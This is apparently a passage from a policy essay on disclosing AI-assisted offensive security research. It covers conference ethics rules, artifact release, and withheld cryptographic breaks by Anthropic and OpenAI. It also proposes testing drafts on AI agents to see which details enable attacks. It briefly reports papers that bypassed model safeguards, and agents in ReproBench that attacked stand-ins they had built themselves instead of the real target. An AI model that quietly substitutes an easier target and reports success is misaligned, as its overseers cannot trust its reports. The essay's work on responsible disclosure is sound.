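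Ninety-one percent of the papers described measures to keep the experiment itself safe, such as isolated test machines. Only 15 percent reported a concrete measure against misuse by others, or about a third if general security advice counts. Nine papers described bypassing a model's safeguards, and none of them mentioned telling the model's developer.

Happe and Cito can count only what the papers report, and some researchers may have taken precautions without mentioning them. The survey also leaves out benchmarks and systems that only generate exploits, so it misses much of the most capable recent work. The counts may also overstate how much the released agents matter, because Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, solved all of RAND's challenges without any meaningful security knowledge in its prompts. An attacker in late 2026 may therefore have little use for a research prototype from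 2024.

### What conferences require

Most of these papers predate the ethics rules that six major security conferences had in place for 2026. Happe and Cito compared the rules, and the table shows the parts most relevant to misuse. "Conditional" means that a rule applies only to some papers or that the conference encourages it but doesn't require it.

| Conference | Separate ethics section | Analysis of benefits and harms | Mitigations | Discussion of misuse |
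|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Required | Conditional |
| IEEE S&P | Required | Conditional | Conditional | – |
| IEEE EuroS&P | – | Required | – | – |
| ACM CCS | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| NDSS | Conditional | Required | Conditional | – |
| ACM AsiaCCS | – | – | – | – |

All six venues can reject a paper on ethical grounds, but none requires every author to discuss misuse. USENIX Security has the most detailed rules and asks authors who offer no mitigation to list the risks that remain. AsiaCCS has only a sentence or two on ethics, which leaves its requirements unclear. Happe and Cito expect that researchers could satisfy most of these rules by writing more about the dangers without doing anything to reduce them.

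Meanwhile, conferences encourage researchers to release everything. Rani (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, notes that USENIX Security even requires artifacts as part of its open-science policy, and that reviewers check whether an artifact works, not whether it is safe to release. Rani is concerned about other people reusing insecure code, but her figures also show how widely artifacts spread, and an author who regrets a release can't recall the copies. Users had copied 71 percent of the code repositories in her study at least once, and another archive recorded an average of 1,283 downloads per artifact.

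A researcher who withholds an attack tool to limit harm goes against the rules that reward openness. Reviewers can't check the results without running the code, and an exaggerated claim about an attack can mislead defenders for years. A conference could have a few reviewers run the code privately and certify the results. Later researchers still wouldn't have the code, but this would be better than having nobody check.

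Happe and colleagues (2026) recommend that publishers require a structured dual-use assessment. It would cover how much the work helps attackers compared with defenders, which safeguards exist, whether the researchers could withdraw the artifact, and how easily others could deploy it. They also recommend that researchers publish a threat model of their agent, including what happens if somebody modifies it, and put components that mainly help attackers behind controlled access. Researchers should also test at least two models and name the exact versions, they write, so that readers can tell how much of the success came from the agent's design.

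They favour open-weight models because defenders can use and inspect them, but they also advise developers to keep models with strong offensive abilities closed and verify who uses them. These recommendations will conflict more as models improve, because fewer will be weak enough at offence to release openly. For work with severe consequences, such as an agent that can sabotage infrastructure, they suggest review before publication, as already happens with some dangerous biology research. This would at least move the decision away from the people who most want to publish, but it would require reviewers who understand the attack.

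### Two results in cryptography

Anthropic published its attack on HAWK in full. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers can't forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. Other cryptographers could check the mathematics and look for the same weakness in related designs, and no user had to replace anything.

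In December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* said that each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first, and they named neither the algorithms nor their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, but both brought forward their own switch to the newer quantum-resistant US standards. They now plan to switch in the first half of 2027, and the weaknesses don't affect the new standards.

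Withholding the method makes sense here, because replacing deployed cryptography takes far longer than patching a browser. Defenders can also switch to the newer standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. But the statement doesn't help organisations decide which systems to replace first if they can't replace everything at once.

The secret may not last, either. Two companies found weaknesses at about the same time, so a third could well do the same, and everyone with a strong model now knows from the announcement that the search is worthwhile. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four to seven months on hacking tasks. If the lag is similar for this kind of mathematics, attackers might have the necessary models before many organisations have finished switching.

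### How outsiders could check a withheld result

For now, outsiders have to trust the institutions involved. The Record reported in December that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, but the US government had briefed the agency. Two competing companies reached similar conclusions, which makes a simple mistake less likely, although the public can't tell whether they found the same weaknesses.

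A challenge could provide stronger evidence. Outsiders would create a new secret key, publish only the matching public key, and ask the companies to forge a signature or decrypt a message. If the companies succeeded, they would show that they can break the scheme without revealing their method. But a public challenge would reveal which algorithm is weak, and it would miss many important weaknesses. An attack a million times faster than the previous best can still be far too slow to run, yet leave users with a much smaller safety margin than they thought they had.

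The companies could also publish a cryptographic hash of their write-up, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. They could later use it to prove that they had exactly this document in December, but not that it was correct. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement is true without revealing why, would in principle be better. However, the statement would normally have to name the algorithm, and turning a long piece of new mathematics into such a proof could be a research project in itself.

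The most practical choice is probably to have independent cryptographers read the full result in confidence and publish a verdict. Some of them should be people whom neither the companies nor the government chose, and the companies should commit to a date for releasing the details. Without a date, a temporary secret can easily become permanent, and other researchers may spend years building on mathematics that someone already knows is unsound.

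### Publishing less, or publishing later

Researchers have several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing, the simplest of which is to leave out the code. The processor experiment and *RECLAIM* suggest that this hinders attackers when the technique is new and delicate. It hinders them much less for an ordinary software flaw, because a strong model can write its own exploit from the patch.

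Withholding the code does serious harm, because defenders lose a way to test their systems and other scientists lose a way to check the paper. Sharing it with people who apply for access would reduce this harm, but skilled attackers can pose as researchers, and honest researchers without a well-known employer may not be approved.

Delaying the technical details helps if most users install the fix during the delay. The Magento attacks suggest that a delay can hold back less capable attackers, but the PaperCut campaign and *CyberBinGym* suggest that it does little against someone who has the patch and a strong model. Defenders still need the details to detect attacks, so a long delay after a patch may now hurt them more than it hurts attackers.

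When no patch can reveal the flaw, as with many hardware attacks, delaying the paper keeps most of the information from attackers while the manufacturer works on a remedy. But a remedy can take years, which is a long time for a doctoral student to wait to publish, and another team may publish first.

Giving selected defenders early access lets them prepare before attackers know about a flaw. It works best when a few recipients can protect many people, as browser makers and large web networks can. Each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak. If each has a 1 percent chance of leaking the details, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 percent with 10 recipients and 39 percent with 50. Such details do leak, as those of PHP2Shell did before their planned release. Early access also favours large organisations, and the owner of a document server at a small company will probably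 hear about the flaw on the same day as the attackers.

A newer option is for researchers to test a draft on an AI model before publishing it. On isolated machines, they would give an agent the draft, a copy of the target and a fixed budget, and see whether it produced a working attack. They would repeat the test without the draft, and again with particular passages removed. If the agent succeeds without the draft, withholding the paper would not protect anyone from attackers who have that model. If it succeeds only when it has one paragraph of settings, the researchers could remove that paragraph and keep the rest.

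This option would harm defenders and science the least, because authors would leave out only the details that make a difference. Based on the experiments on patches, model fees would range from a few dollars to a few thousand dollars per paper. Preparing the target would take longer, but researchers who have demonstrated an attack already have one. They would have to avoid sending an unpublished attack to an outside service that might store it, which may mean using a weaker model on their own machines.

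However, the results would be hard to interpret if the agent failed. A model might refuse the task, as GPT-5 often did, or attack a stand-in it had built itself, as the agents in *ReproBench* did. Even ten genuine failures in a row would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26 percent. The result also applies only to current models, which is a serious limitation for hardware research.

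Nobody seems to have shown that testing drafts this way reduces real attacks. The closest evidence is the experiment in which Ullah and colleagues removed published material from CVE-Genie's input. It suggests that the method can identify which details matter, but it also shows that a useful clue can easily remain, as when the developers' own test made up for the missing PoC. Authors would therefore have to test the draft together with everything else public about the flaw.
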